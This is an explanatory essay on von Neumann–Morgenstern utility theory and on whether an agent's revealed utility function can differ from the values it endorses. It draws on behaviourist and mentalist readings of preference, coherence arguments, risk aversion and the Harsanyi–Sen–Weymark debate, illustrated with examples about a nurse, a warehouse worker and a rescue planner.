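# When an agent's von Neumann–Morgenstern utility function differs from the values it endorses

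## What is a von Neumann–Morgenstern utility function, and what does it mean to endorse one?

A von Neumann–Morgenstern (VNM) utility function assigns numbers to outcomes in a way that summarises how an agent, such as a person, a company or a machine, chooses between risky options. An option's expected utility is the average of the numbers assigned to its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. The agent always prefers the option with the higher expected utility. The function is named after the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern, whose 1944 book on game theory set out the conditions under which preferences can be summarised this way.

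Some agents also have opinions about what is worth having. A person may endorse most of her preferences and wish she did not have the rest. The utility function that summarises her choices and the values she would defend then seem to be two different things. Comparing them takes care, because the utility function comes from a theorem that has very little to do with what people think of their own preferences.

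### Lotteries and the four axioms

At the start of the twentieth century, Vilfredo Pareto and others doubted that numerical utilities meant anything. They held that choices reveal only an order. If someone prefers tea to coffee and coffee to milk, the utilities 3, 2 and 1 represent that order, but so do 100, 0 and −8, as the textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* points out. Averages of such numbers are not meaningful, and Katie Steele and H. Orri Stefánsson show why in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015). If one coin toss leads to outcomes numbered 2 and 4, and another to outcomes numbered 0 and 5, the averages are 3 and 2.5. Changing the 5 to 10 keeps the outcomes in the same order but raises the second average to 5, so the second toss now has the higher average.

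Frank Ramsey showed in 1926, and von Neumann later rediscovered, that an agent's choices between gambles can determine the spacing of its utilities as well as their order. These gambles are called lotteries, and each is a set of possible outcomes with a probability for each outcome. A sure outcome also counts as a lottery, and so, in Abram Demski's summary of the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, does any gamble whose prizes are lotteries. Von Neumann and Morgenstern put four conditions, or axioms, on an agent's preferences between lotteries.

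- Completeness: of any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them. Johanna Thoma, in *Decision Theory*, describes someone who has lived in Germany all her life and simply has no preference between Nebraska and Wyoming, which breaks the axiom.
- Transitivity: an agent that likes B at least as much as A, and C at least as much as B, likes C at least as much as A. A man who would choose Rome over the mountains, home over Rome and the mountains over home breaks it.
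- Continuity: if B lies between A and C in the agent's ranking, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good, to the agent, as B. People who cross a road to pick up a dropped $10 bill accept a minuscule chance of death for a small gain, which is the kind of trade the axiom requires.
- Independence: an agent that likes B at least as much as A still does so after someone mixes each of them, in the same proportion, with a third lottery C. Someone who likes tea at least as much as coffee must like a coin toss between tea and milk at least as much as one between coffee and milk.

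To have a von Neumann–Morgenstern utility function, an agent must care only about the final chances of each prize, not about how many draws lead there. The forum post *VNM expected utility theory* adds that the agent must know the probabilities and must not care about the source of the randomness.

The theorem states that, for a finite set of outcomes, an agent's preferences satisfy these axioms if and only if there is a function u from outcomes to real numbers such that the agent likes lottery M at least as much as lottery L exactly when EU(M) ≥ EU(L). The expected utility of L is EU(L) = p₁u(O₁) + p₂u(O₂) + … + pₙu(Oₙ), where pₖ is the probability of outcome Oₖ under L.

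Many people have preferences that no VNM utility function can represent. In an example from the economist Allais, which Steele and Stefánsson retell in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone draws one of 100 numbered tickets. The first choice is between $2400 for certain and a lottery that pays nothing on ticket 1, $2500 on tickets 2 to 34 and $2400 on the rest. Many people take the certain money. The second choice is the same except that tickets 35 to 100 pay nothing under either option, which leaves a 34% chance of $2400 against a 33% chance of $2500. Many now choose the chance of $2500. No utilities fit both choices, because the first requires 0.34u($2400) to exceed 0.33u($2500) + 0.01u($0) and the second requires the reverse. Someone with both preferences therefore has no VNM utility function to compare with the values she would defend.

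### Building a utility function

Suppose a nurse named Ines has three job offers, and she likes the hospice best, the city hospital next and a private clinic least. We assign the hospice a utility of 1 and the clinic a utility of 0. To find the hospital's utility, we use a procedure called the standard gamble, which offers her a choice between the hospital for certain and a gamble that gives her the hospice with probability p and the clinic otherwise. She takes the gamble at p = 0.9 but keeps the hospital at p = 0.5. The continuity axiom guarantees that she is indifferent at some value of p, which for Ines is 0.7. The hospital's utility is therefore 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7.

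The method also works for outcomes beyond the two ends of the scale. If Ines is indifferent between the hospice for certain and a coin flip between a fourth job and the clinic, the fourth job has utility 2, because half of 2 is 1, the utility of the hospice.

The utilities of the three jobs determine how Ines ranks lotteries over them. Consider an even chance of the hospice or the hospital. By independence, we can replace the hospital with the gamble Ines finds equally good, a 0.7 chance of the hospice and otherwise the clinic. The whole lottery then gives a 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.85 chance of the hospice and otherwise the clinic, and its expected utility is also 0.85. Most of the proof consists of reducing every lottery over the three jobs in this way to a single chance of getting the best one. Ines prefers whichever lottery gives the higher chance.

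To find Ines's utilities, the method assumes that she maximises expected utility, which may look circular. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* defends it as ordinary measurement that works backwards from choices to desires, using the rule that normally derives choices from desires. The method can also fail, so it is more than an empty definition. For example, no number would fit Ines's preferences if she ranked the hospice above the hospital but preferred the hospital to every gamble between the hospice and the clinic, however good the odds.

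The 0 and the 1 were arbitrary. Replacing u with 4u + 1, as Steele and Stefánsson do in a similar example, gives the clinic, hospital and hospice utilities of 1, 3.8 and 5 and leaves Ines's preferences unchanged. In general, for any a > 0 and any b, the expected value of au + b is a × EU + b, because the probabilities in a lottery add up to 1. Multiplying by a positive number and adding a constant doesn't change how the lotteries are ranked. Celsius and Fahrenheit differ in the same way. On every permitted scale, the hospital is 70% of the way from the clinic to the hospice. Conversely, any two functions that represent the same preferences differ at most by such a change of zero and unit.

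Other changes can affect which gambles an agent accepts, even when they keep the outcomes in the same order. Squaring Ines's numbers gives 0, 0.49 and 1, which preserves the order, but an agent with those utilities would give up the hospital for a 60% chance of the hospice, and Ines would not. If the values someone defends and the values that summarise her choices differ only in zero and unit, the difference does not matter. There is a gap between them only when no choice of a > 0 and b can remove the difference.

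Because the zero and unit of each utility function are arbitrary, it makes no sense to say that Ines's choices favour the hospice "more strongly" than she herself does unless both functions are put on the same scale. The comparisons below therefore set the clinic to 0 and the hospice to 1 in both functions.

### What the theorem leaves open

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that a utility function exists, but their proof does not show that Ines keeps the number 0.7 in her head, could report it if asked, or would be content to learn of it. Thoma stresses that theorems of this family show only that an agent *can* be represented as maximising expected utility, which leaves room for other representations of the same preferences. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* sets out the argument from the axioms to the rule that rational agents maximise expected utility. One premise of that argument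 is that the function from the theorem is the agent's *true* utility function, rather than only a representation of the agent's preferences. The theorem does not establish this premise, so it needs a separate defence.

Steele and Stefánsson take up the same worry about a later theorem by Leonard Savage, which derives the agent's probabilities as well as its utilities. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory*, they grant that an agent could satisfy all of Savage's axioms while its preferences were "quite disconnected from her actual beliefs and desires". They still think the best explanation of such orderly preferences will usually be that the function tracks what the agent wants. That is a reasonable default, but it supports only the claim that the function probably tracks the agent's desires, and an agent can desire something without endorsing it.

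The function also doesn't measure how well the agent's life goes. *VNM expected utility theory* calls it a "decision utility" and distinguishes it from welfare. If Ines picks the hospice out of duty and is miserable there, her function still assigns the hospice a utility of 1.

The word "preference" is also ambiguous. It can mean a disposition to choose one thing over another or a judgement that one thing is better, and the theorem applies to either if the axioms hold. Comparing Ines's choices with her values requires the first meaning for her choices, so her VNM utility function is the one that fits what she is disposed to choose. A choice based on a mistake about the options does not count as a difference between that function and her values. In an example from *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, someone passes over a banana because she wrongly thinks it is made of wax, so her choice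 reveals only a false belief about the banana.

### Four functions with one name

People use "the agent's utility function" for at least four things. The VNM utility function is the one described so far.

The implemented utility function is the function that the agent's decision procedure computes with, if there is one. Ines, who goes by feel, probably has none. A program that stores a score for each outcome has one, but it can differ from the program's VNM function. Suppose the scores are 1, 10 and 100, and the program picks the lottery with the highest geometric mean, which it finds by raising each score to the power of its probability and multiplying the results. An even chance of 1 or 100 has a geometric mean of 10, so the program is indifferent between that lottery and the middle outcome. The standard gamble therefore gives the middle outcome a utility of 0.5, halfway between the other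 two, while its stored score is only one eleventh of the way from 1 to 100. The VNM function here is the logarithm of the implemented one. Some writers merge the two by definition. The forum post *Is "VNM-agent" one of several options, for what minds can grow up* defines a "VNM agent" as an entity that has a fixed utility function and chooses by it, which is a much stronger condition than satisfying the axioms.

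The believed utility function is the one the agent thinks its choices maximise, and the agent can be wrong about this. Thoma remarks that the advice to maximise expected utility is useful only to agents with intuitive access to their own degrees of belief and strengths of desire, and the axioms don't provide that access.

An agent's endorsed utility function is the one it would stand by after reflection. An agent can have one without thinking in numbers. In the standard gamble, we could ask Ines which choice she would stand by after considering the relevant facts, rather than which option she would take. If she would defend giving up the hospital for any better-than-even chance of the hospice, her endorsed value for the hospital is 0.5. Asking the same question about other outcomes gives a whole function if her considered answers also satisfy the axioms, which they may not. To endorse the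 function is to want one's choices to follow it. Briefly approving of it isn't enough, nor is thinking that following it would be pleasant.

Believing that one has a value is therefore different from approving of it. The belief is a factual claim about oneself, and evidence about one's choices can show that it is false. A person may still approve of a value after learning that their choices don't reflect it. They may also have a value they never approved of, like a gambler who knows exactly how much he will risk for a thrill and thinks the risk is foolish. The table shows the possibilities for Ines, whose choices always give the hospital a utility of 0.7.

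| Situation | Value in her choices (VNM) | Value she believes she has | Value she endorses |
|---|---|---|---|
| No gap, accurate self-image | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Unknown gap | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Known gap | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| No gap, mistaken self-image | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.7 |

In an unknown gap, the agent is mistaken about what its choices maximise. Ines thinks she would leave the hospital for a 60% chance of the hospice, and approves of that, but she would in fact stay. In a known gap, she knows she would stay and wishes she were bolder. In the last row, she thinks she is bolder than she would like to be, but her choices are already as cautious as she wants.

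### Two sizes of gap

In all these rows, Ines's choices and her endorsed values put the jobs in the same order. Any differences are only in the spacing between jobs, so her choices can conflict with her values only in gambles, and only in some of them. When the alternative is the hospital for certain, they conflict only if the chance of the hospice is between 50% and 70%. A difference in spacing also requires at least three outcomes, because with two, all functions that order them correctly are rescalings of each other.

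An agent's utility function can also rank outcomes differently from the values it endorses. Suppose Ines would endorse ranking the hospice first of the three, yet chooses the hospital whenever she can have either. Her choices show this difference even when no lotteries are involved.

A ranking gap is easier to see than a spacing gap, but it isn't necessarily more harmful. If Ines picks a job with an endorsed value of 0.50 over one with an endorsed value of 0.51, she loses 0.01 of endorsed value. With the spacing gap above, she will turn down a 69% chance of the hospice to keep a hospital post with an endorsed value of 0.50, and so lose 0.19.

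Whether either kind of gap can exist is disputed, because on one view a utility function only summarizes an agent's preferences, so there is nothing else for it to misrepresent. If gaps do exist, it is also unclear whether an agent can find its own, since its picture of itself may be what is wrong, and whether finding one would change how it chooses.

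## If utility only summarises choices, can there be a gap at all?

On the behavioural reading of decision theory, "utility" names a pattern in what an agent chooses or would choose, and nothing in the agent's mind has to correspond to it. Many economists take this view. Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer defended a strict version in their 2008 paper "The case for mindless economics". Moscati's *On the recent philosophy of decision theory* (2021) reports that they treat "utility maximization" and "choice" as synonyms. On their account, someone prefers x to y if and only if she would choose x over y given the opportunity.

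There is a short argument that no gap can exist. An agent's utility function is whichever function fits its choices. Of the options it has, an agent most values the one its utility function ranks highest. An agent therefore always chooses what it values most, so it makes no sense to say that Ines, the nurse with three job offers, chooses against her values.

The argument goes wrong when it moves from "utility", a technical term that economists may define as they like, to "values", an ordinary word that already has a meaning. In *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*, Meacham and Weisberg (2011) keep the two apart by writing "utility*" for the quantity economists have defined. Anyone whose preferences satisfy the axioms maximises expected utility*, but no definition can settle whether utility* has much to do with what that person wants. In *Must rational intentions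 maximize utility?*, Wedgwood gives a deliberately silly definition, on which "preferring" A to B means expecting more money from A than from B. These "preferences" satisfy the axioms automatically, but it doesn't follow that people care only about money, or that they should. Someone who always chose this way would never pay more for insurance than its expected payout.

The behavioural definition rules out a gap between Ines's choices and her VNM utility function, but she can still be wrong about which gambles she would take, or wish that she chose differently. A behaviourist who distrusts talk of wishes can translate this one into what Ines would say after thinking it over, or what she would advise a friend with the same three offers to do, and these may not match what she would do herself.

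### A worker who always takes overtime

Suppose Marek works in a warehouse and says he values rest above money. Most weeks his employer offers him a Saturday shift for an extra $200, and he always takes it. He knows how tired the shifts leave him and that nobody has ever got into trouble for refusing one.

On the behavioural reading, Marek prefers the shift and the $200 to a free Saturday, because that is what he chooses. His description of himself is false if he means it to describe his preferences. Since he also approves of putting rest first, he has an unknown gap. If a friend went through his payslips with him, he might conclude that he does prefer the money and wish that he didn't, and the gap would then be known.

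On the mentalist reading, utility measures a real state of the agent that helps cause its choices. This allows two explanations of Marek's behaviour. His report may be false, because he wants the money more than he admits. Or his report may be true, but his choice may not express what he values. Perhaps he says yes out of habit before he has thought about Saturday, or he can't bear to disappoint the supervisor who asks him. Meacham and Weisberg mention people who know that cockroaches are harmless but would still rather leave the room than brush one off a desk. Fear keeps these people from acting on what they believe and want, and habit could do the same to Marek.

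Both explanations predict that Marek will say yes next week, so his record of accepted shifts cannot show which is right. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) makes this point about algorithms that try to infer people's goals from their behaviour. Such an algorithm has to split behaviour into a reward function, which scores outcomes, and a planner, which turns the scores into actions. The paper argues that observed behaviour alone does not determine the split, so the algorithm needs assumptions about which splits are reasonable. Marek's record could come from a reward function that favours money and a competent planner, or from a reward function that favours rest and a planner that reliably picks the lower-scoring option.

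Suppose the employer starts offering shifts by text message, and Marek begins to turn them down. A mentalist might conclude that he valued rest all along and that the supervisor's presence had kept him from choosing it. A behaviourist can describe the same facts by saying that Marek prefers $200 and a pleased supervisor to a free Saturday, but prefers a free Saturday to $200 alone. They agree about what he will do in each situation but disagree about whether pleasing the supervisor is one of the things he wants or an obstacle to getting what he wants.

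### Does utility name a state of mind?

Dietrich and List's *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics* (2016) is the best-known defence of mentalism in economics. They accuse Gul and Pesendorfer of confusing the evidence for a theory with what the theory is about. Archaeologists dig up pots and pans, but their theories are about how people lived. Similarly, even if choices were the only evidence economists had, they could still be evidence of something else, namely preferences. Dietrich and List also see no reason to limit the evidence to choices, since other sciences keep finding ways to observe what they once could only guess at. Marek's sincere statements and his relief when the warehouse cancels a shift would also count as evidence.

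Dietrich and List then argue that we should accept as real whatever our best theories posit, and that our best theories of choice posit preferences. Moscati objects that this makes preferences real by fiat. He adds that a respectable rival approach explains choices by simple rules, without positing preferences. If Marek follows the rule "say yes to any shift", nothing in his mind ranks money above rest, even though a function that does so fits his choices perfectly. This is a good objection to inferring a real mental state from a successful theory. It doesn't affect the point about pots and pans, which is only that the behaviourist hasn't ruled such states out.

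Mentalists also disagree about which mental state a preference is. The philosopher Daniel Hausman, whose 2012 book Moscati discusses, calls preferences "total comparative evaluations". In this sense, someone prefers a free Saturday if they judge it better after taking into account everything they consider relevant, including moral commitments. Hausman and others argue that preferences cannot simply be choices, because choices also depend on beliefs, as with the banana that someone took for wax. Erik Angner replies that economists rarely have such demanding judgements in mind, and in practice mean something closer to simple desires. Preferences in Hausman's sense are close to what an agent endorses, so on his account Marek would mostly fail to choose what he prefers. Marek's choices differ from his considered view as much as before, but "preference" now refers to the considered view.

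Thoma (2021), in *Folk Psychology and the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, defends the behavioural reading against mentalists by using the everyday explanations of action, in terms of beliefs and desires, that mentalists themselves appeal to. These explanations cite broad desires, such as the desire to drink some coffee. Decision theory uses preferences about far more specific outcomes, such as drinking coffee in the morning, on a day when one isn't running late, with enough left for one's flatmate. Few people have a separate attitude to each of these outcomes, so a mentalist who treats every preference in the model as a state of mind credits people with states they probably lack. Choices also come from impulse, habit and a sense of obligation, not just deliberation, and researchers have applied decision theory successfully to rats and pigeons. The behavioural reading covers all these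 cases without assumptions about the agent's mental states.

Thoma accepts that people have desires. She thinks we should infer the broad ones from patterns in their choices, and that this is easier if we don't also treat the utility function as a mental state. Her behaviourism therefore allows for a gap, because a utility function can fit Marek's choices without reflecting his desire for rest. To rule this out, a behaviourist needs the stronger claim, which Dietrich and List attribute to Gul and Pesendorfer, that two theories with the same implications for choice are the same theory. "Marek wants money" and "Marek wants rest but can't say no" would then mean the same thing whenever they predicted that he would work the same shifts. That is hard to believe, because they imply different things about how he feels on Friday night.

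Okasha (2015), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, argues that the mentalist reading is better for describing how agents choose, but that we cannot do without the behavioural reading when saying how they ought to choose. An earlier example suggests one reason for the second claim. The program that ranked lotteries by geometric mean satisfied every axiom without maximising the average of its stored scores. If utilities are real states of an agent, as those scores were, the axioms alone give the agent no reason to maximise their average. On the behavioural reading, "maximise expected utility" means only "have preferences that satisfy the axioms", so any argument for the axioms is also an argument for following that advice.

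The advice is of little use to Marek, however, because his choices are already perfectly consistent, and it requires nothing more. One could try to build endorsement into the theory by counting something as a preference only when a person's choices and words agree. Buchak (2009), reviewing José Luis Bermúdez's *Decision Theory and Rationality*, sets out Bermúdez's objection to this proposal. Marek's choices and words disagree, so he has to decide which to endorse. For that he needs a further considered preference, and so on without end. This regress is a serious problem for anyone who wants decision theory to produce the endorsement, but less of one for someone like Marek, who may simply have a settled opinion about his Saturdays.

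Meacham and Weisberg reject defining belief and utility through representation theorems, such as von Neumann and Morgenstern's. They imagine that Sherlock Holmes, whose preferences satisfy the axioms of such a theorem, is struck on the head. He wakes with the beliefs and desires of his enemy Moriarty but keeps his old preferences. He now wants to put Irene Adler in peril and is confident that a certain plan would do so, yet he prefers the plan that keeps her safe and acts on it. The theorem assigns him the same probabilities and utilities as before the blow, but these no longer match his beliefs and desires.

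Someone might object that this could not happen, because a desire that never affects what a person does is not a desire. Meacham and Weisberg answer that this assumes a link between desire and choice that isn't part of the theorem. If the assumption is empirical, it needs evidence, and they think the evidence is against it. If it is true by definition, "desire" here just means utility*. Much of their evidence is less relevant here, because it concerns people who violate the axioms and so have no VNM utility function. The Holmes case is relevant to the gap, because his preferences satisfy the axioms throughout. *Radical interpretation and decision theory* disputes a related argument, associated with David Lewis and Donald Davidson, that someone who knew all the physical facts about an agent could use such theorems to work out what it believes and desires.

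### Every policy maximises something

If outcomes may include everything an agent does, some utility function fits any agent's choices. So it is less clear than it has seemed which function fits Marek's.

A policy is a rule that tells an agent what to do in every situation it might meet, and a deterministic policy never leaves the decision to chance. We write a complete history as h = (o₁, a₁, o₂, a₂, …, oₙ, aₙ), where oₖ is what the agent observes at step k and aₖ is what it then does. For any deterministic policy π, define

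U(h) = 1 if every action in h is the one π requires at that point, and U(h) = 0 otherwise.

An agent that follows π always ends up with a history worth 1, whatever it observes, so its expected utility is 1. No policy can do better, because no history is worth more than 1. A policy with a 10% chance of departing from π at some point has an expected utility of 0.9. So π maximises the expected value of U, and any policy with some chance of visibly departing from it does not.

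The construction works for any π. A worker who accepts shifts only on dates that are prime numbers maximises a function of this kind, and so does one who refuses every shift. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* concludes that any history of behaviour is compatible with having a coherent utility function. Rohin Shah used the same fact to argue that maximising some utility function doesn't make behaviour goal-directed. The forum post *comment on coherence arguments do not imply goal directed* accepts that his argument is technically sound but says it misses an important connection between coherence and goals.

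Agents that randomise are a partial exception. A randomising policy's expected utility is an average of the expected utilities of deterministic policies, so at least one of them does at least as well. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025) proves, in its own formal setting, that every environment has a deterministic optimal policy. An agent that tosses a coin between two actions can therefore be optimal, but never uniquely optimal.

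Suppose Marek's colleague Hanna also values rest above money, and turns down every shift. She does what she endorses. Her policy also maximises the function that gives 1 to histories in which she refuses every shift and 0 to all others. The function she endorses grades histories by how much rest and money they contain, and changing the zero or unit doesn't turn one function into the other. If we took the constructed function to be her VNM utility function, we would have to say that Hanna has a gap, and so does nearly everyone else. If we also let "whatever I do is best" count as an endorsed function, the gap could disappear for everyone, including Marek.

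Part of the problem is that a policy contains less information than the theorem requires. Von Neumann and Morgenstern started from preferences between *all* lotteries over outcomes, but Hanna's policy covers only the choices she will face. We could ask her to compare a year in which she somehow worked one Saturday with a year in which she worked forty. She would much prefer the first, but the constructed function assigns 0 to both, so it is not her VNM utility function. This test relies on preferences between things Hanna can never choose. Moscati notes that many economic models also rely on such preferences, and that critics of Gul and Pesendorfer cite this as a reason against equating preference with choice.

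We can also restrict what counts as an outcome. The forum post *a simple toy coherence theorem* assigns value only to the state of the world at some final time, not to the actions that lead there. If every final state has the same value, every policy is still optimal. Otherwise, a policy can fail to be optimal. Suppose Marek can end any month either tired with an extra $800 or rested with nothing extra. If he ends January tired and February rested, with both results open to him each time, he maximises a function of these final states only if it gives them equal value. If he ends every month tired, his choices fit a function that ranks the extra $800 above being rested, while the function he endorses ranks them the other way. This gap is informative about Marek because his choices could have matched the values he endorses.

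### How finely to describe the outcomes

A coarse description of outcomes can leave out something the agent cares about, making a consistent agent look inconsistent. The man discussed earlier has preferences that run in a circle, since he prefers Rome to the mountains, home to Rome, and the mountains to home. Suppose he feels like a coward if he stays home after turning down the mountains, but not after turning down Rome. "Home" then covers two different outcomes, and separating them removes the circle. From best to worst, he ranks home after refusing Rome, Rome, the mountains, and home after refusing the mountains.

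Allais's example can be handled the same way if we split the outcome of winning nothing into plain bad luck and bad luck with regret, the regret coming from having turned down a certain $2400. Suppose the utilities are 1.05 for $2500, 1 for $2400, 0 for plain bad luck and −1 for bad luck with regret. In the first choice, the certain $2400 has a utility of 1, and the gamble has an expected utility of 0.33 × 1.05 + 0.66 × 1 − 0.01 × 1 = 0.9965. In the second, the expected utility is 0.33 × 1.05 = 0.3465 for the chance of $2500 and 0.34 for the chance of $2400. Both popular choices now maximise expected utility. Whether someone who feels no such regret can treat risks differently from how she thinks she should is a separate question.

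If people really feel the regret or the shame, these descriptions are improvements. But the same method would work even if they felt nothing. Meacham and Weisberg describe shoppers who drive across town to save $10 on $50 of groceries, but won't make the same drive to save $10 on a $2295 computer. We could suppose that they get more pleasure from a bargain when the discount is a fifth of the price. Meacham and Weisberg object that if we may add every impulse, bias and habit in this way, utility becomes "just the residue of preference once belief is factored out". It is then trivially true that people maximise it.

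Some rule has to limit how finely we divide outcomes. Buchak's review discusses two candidates, using an experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman in which a disease threatens 600 people. People tend to prefer saving 200 for certain to a one-third chance of saving everyone. But when the same options are described as 400 certain deaths or a one-third chance that nobody dies, they tend to prefer the gamble. An invariance rule would forbid us to treat "200 saved" and "400 lost" as different outcomes. Bermúdez objects that a theory with this rule cannot predict what people do, since they evidently respond to the wording. The philosopher John Broome proposed instead that two outcomes count as different only if it can be rational to prefer one to the other. Bermúdez replies that we would already need to know which preferences are rational to apply this rule.

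Broome's rule can also prevent the comparison that would reveal a gap. Suppose Marek accepts shifts when his supervisor asks in person and refuses them by text, but thinks that how he is asked is no reason at all to give up a Saturday. If he is right, the rule forbids us to distinguish outcomes by how he was asked. No function then gives each of his choices the higher value, so he has no VNM utility function to compare with his values. If we allow the distinction, a function fits his choices. It gives weight to the supervisor's presence and his endorsed function gives it none, so the two functions differ.

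Outcomes should therefore include the features that Marek's choices respond to, even those he thinks are irrelevant. They should not include the feature "being what Marek chose", because it would fit any choice he could make. The best way to avoid inventing features to fit his choices is to fix the list first and then test it on new choices. If pleasing the supervisor is really part of what Marek's choices maximise, it should help to predict more than his Saturdays, such as whether he gives up his lunch break when the supervisor asks.

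## Can an agent rank outcomes as it endorses and still treat risks differently?

Suppose a planner at a rescue service believes that every life saved counts equally, so that saving x people is worth v(x) = x. She can send a boat that will certainly save 36 people, or a helicopter that has an even chance of saving 100 and otherwise saves nobody. By her own measure the helicopter is better, since it saves 50 people on average, but she sends the boat. In this and her other choices, she acts as if saving x people were worth u(x) = √x, which gives the boat an expected utility of 6 and the helicopter 5.

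Unlike Marek, the planner never reverses the ranking she believes in. Because √x rises with x, she always sends whichever of two boats saves more people. The functions differ only in how they space the outcomes. If both scales run from 0 for nobody saved to 1 for 100 people saved, saving 36 people scores 0.36 on v and 0.6 on u. So when the helicopter's chance of success is between 36% and 60%, she keeps the boat, even though the helicopter has the higher expected value under v.

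She finds 25 certain rescues exactly as good as the original helicopter, because √25 = 5. Economists call this number her certainty equivalent. With 100 people at stake, it is also the number of certain rescues at which her caution can lose the most lives on average. To keep 25 certain rescues, she will turn down a just-under-50% chance of saving everyone, and so give up almost 25 lives on average.

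### A different value for lives, or a dislike of risk?

The planner's choice has two natural explanations. She may care less about each further life once she has saved some, even if she says otherwise, or she may care about all of them equally but dislike the risk of saving nobody. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) illustrates the difference with two coffee drinkers who both prefer one cup for certain to a coin flip between two cups and none. One can't tolerate a second cup, while the other would enjoy it as much as the first but wants to be sure of getting some coffee.

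Standard economics describes both drinkers with the same kind of function, one that rises more slowly as the number of cups grows. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* finds this strange, because people who love the thrill of gambling can still value each extra pound less the more money they have, and a miser who values every pound equally can still hate risk.

If the planner's choices satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, we can't learn from any further choice which explanation is right. We can describe her as averaging √x, or as counting lives one for one and valuing each lottery by the square of its average √x. On the second description, rescuing 36 people for sure is worth 36 and the helicopter is worth (0.5 × 10)² = 25. Squaring doesn't change the order of positive numbers, so the two descriptions agree about every pair of lotteries. Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015), in *The Utilitarian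 Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem*, credit the economist John Weymark with a similar reminder. The axioms concern only how an agent orders lotteries, and we represent that order by an average because it is convenient.

Under both descriptions, she ranks lotteries by their average √x, so her VNM utility function is √x. Only a mentalist would ask which description is closer to what goes on in her head.

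This does not yet show that she has a gap, because "every life counts equally" does not determine how to choose between lotteries. If she would conclude on reflection that she should have sent the helicopter, her endorsed utility function is v, up to the choice of zero and unit, and the gap is real. If she would stand by her choice of the boat and her other cautious choices, her endorsed utility function is √x and there is no gap. Then v still measures how much good she thinks each rescue does, but she does not think she should maximise its average.

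### Does a utility function measure how good an outcome is?

Economists and philosophers have argued for decades over whether someone can hold such a view. The argument began in 1955, when the economist John Harsanyi published a theorem that he took to support utilitarianism, the doctrine that the best outcome is the one with the greatest sum of well-being. He assumed that the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms hold for the ranking of lotteries by how good they are for each person, and for the ranking by how good they are overall. He also assumed the Pareto principle: if one lottery is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good overall, and if it is also better for someone, it is better overall. It follows that the overall ranking orders lotteries by the expected value of u₁ + u₂ + … + uₙ, where each uₖ is a VNM utility function for person k, on a suitable scale.

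Amartya Sen objected that this is a sum of VNM utilities, and that nobody had shown it to be a sum of well-being. Weymark later made the objection precise. A person's preferences between lotteries determine their VNM function u, except for its zero and unit. Let g be the amount of good that each outcome contains for that person. The assumptions guarantee only that g and u rank riskless outcomes in the same order, so g could be f(u) for any increasing function f. If f is not a straight line, differences in g are not proportional to differences in u. The planner's view of lives has this form, with f(u) = u².

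To equate the two quantities, Harsanyi needed another premise, which John Broome calls Bernoulli's hypothesis. In *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025) state it as the claim that one prospect is at least as good for a person as another if and only if it gives at least as much expected well-being. If that is true, the expected values of g and u both rank prospects by how good they are for the person, so by the uniqueness part of the theorem, g and u can differ only in their zero point and unit.

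The axioms do not imply Bernoulli's hypothesis. Broome's chapter *The Coherence of Good* (1991) argues that the ranking of prospects by goodness satisfies the axioms, and so follows the expected value of some utility function. But g could still be the square of that function. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk add that the hypothesis looks implausible at first, as Broome pointed out, because it makes a good life no better than an even chance of a life twice as good or one worth nothing. For the planner, it implies that 50 certain rescues are as good as a coin flip between 100 and none. Many people who think that lives count equally would hesitate to accept that.

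Harsanyi replied to Sen that a person who obeys the axioms will use VNM utilities in every policy decision anyway, so refusing to call them welfare is only a "cumbersome camouflage operation". This misses the point of the objection, because someone can use √x as her utility for x lives in every decision and still believe that the hundredth life matters as much as the first. Her utility function then does not express that belief.

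### Greaves's reply

Greaves gives a better defence of Harsanyi in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*. Sen's objection assumes that "well-being" already referred to a definite quantity, which might or might not match VNM utility. Greaves doubts that it did. She imagines people moving cubic packages of various sizes through doorways of various widths. Everyone knows what it means for one package to be bigger than another, but the question of whether a package "twice as big" needs a doorway twice as wide has no answer, because "twice as big" could refer to side length, face area or volume.

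Greaves thinks that before the 1940s it was clear which lives were better, but several scales fitted what people said about how *much* better. Harsanyi could therefore choose the VNM scale without contradicting anyone. Similarly, a modern physicist may decide that "mass" means rest mass, although Newton's followers never had to choose between rest mass and relativistic mass. On this view, whether VNM utility is really well-being is a question about how to use the word "well-being".

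The reply works well for an agent whose values only put outcomes in order. If Ines thinks the hospice is better than the hospital and the hospital better than the clinic, but has no opinion about how much better, then her choices between gambles can't misrepresent such an opinion. She could have a spacing gap only if she also held considered views about which gambles to take, as she did in the earlier example.

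The planner is a harder case because she has an opinion about how much better one outcome is than another. Greaves concedes that Harsanyi's critics would be right if "well-being" definitely referred to a scale fixed independently of gambles. The planner seems to have such a scale, since she can count people. She says that going from 90 people saved to 100 is as great an improvement as going from none to ten. But her choices give the change from none to ten about six times as much weight, because √10 is 3.16 and √100 − √90 is 0.51.

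A defender of Greaves might answer that "as great an improvement" is as vague as "twice as big". Greaves warns against assuming that a word has a precise meaning just because a speaker feels sure that it does. But the planner can connect her claim to choices that involve no risk. Suppose she would take up to $2 million from the roads budget to save one more person, whether she has already saved nobody or 99 people. If each dollar for roads does the same amount of good, and the good done by roads and by rescues adds up, then every life she saves is worth the same. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk discuss a similar method and point out that it has the weakness of ruling out interactions between the goods. The method still gives the planner's words a meaning that doesn't depend on any gamble, so Greaves's reply does not apply to her.

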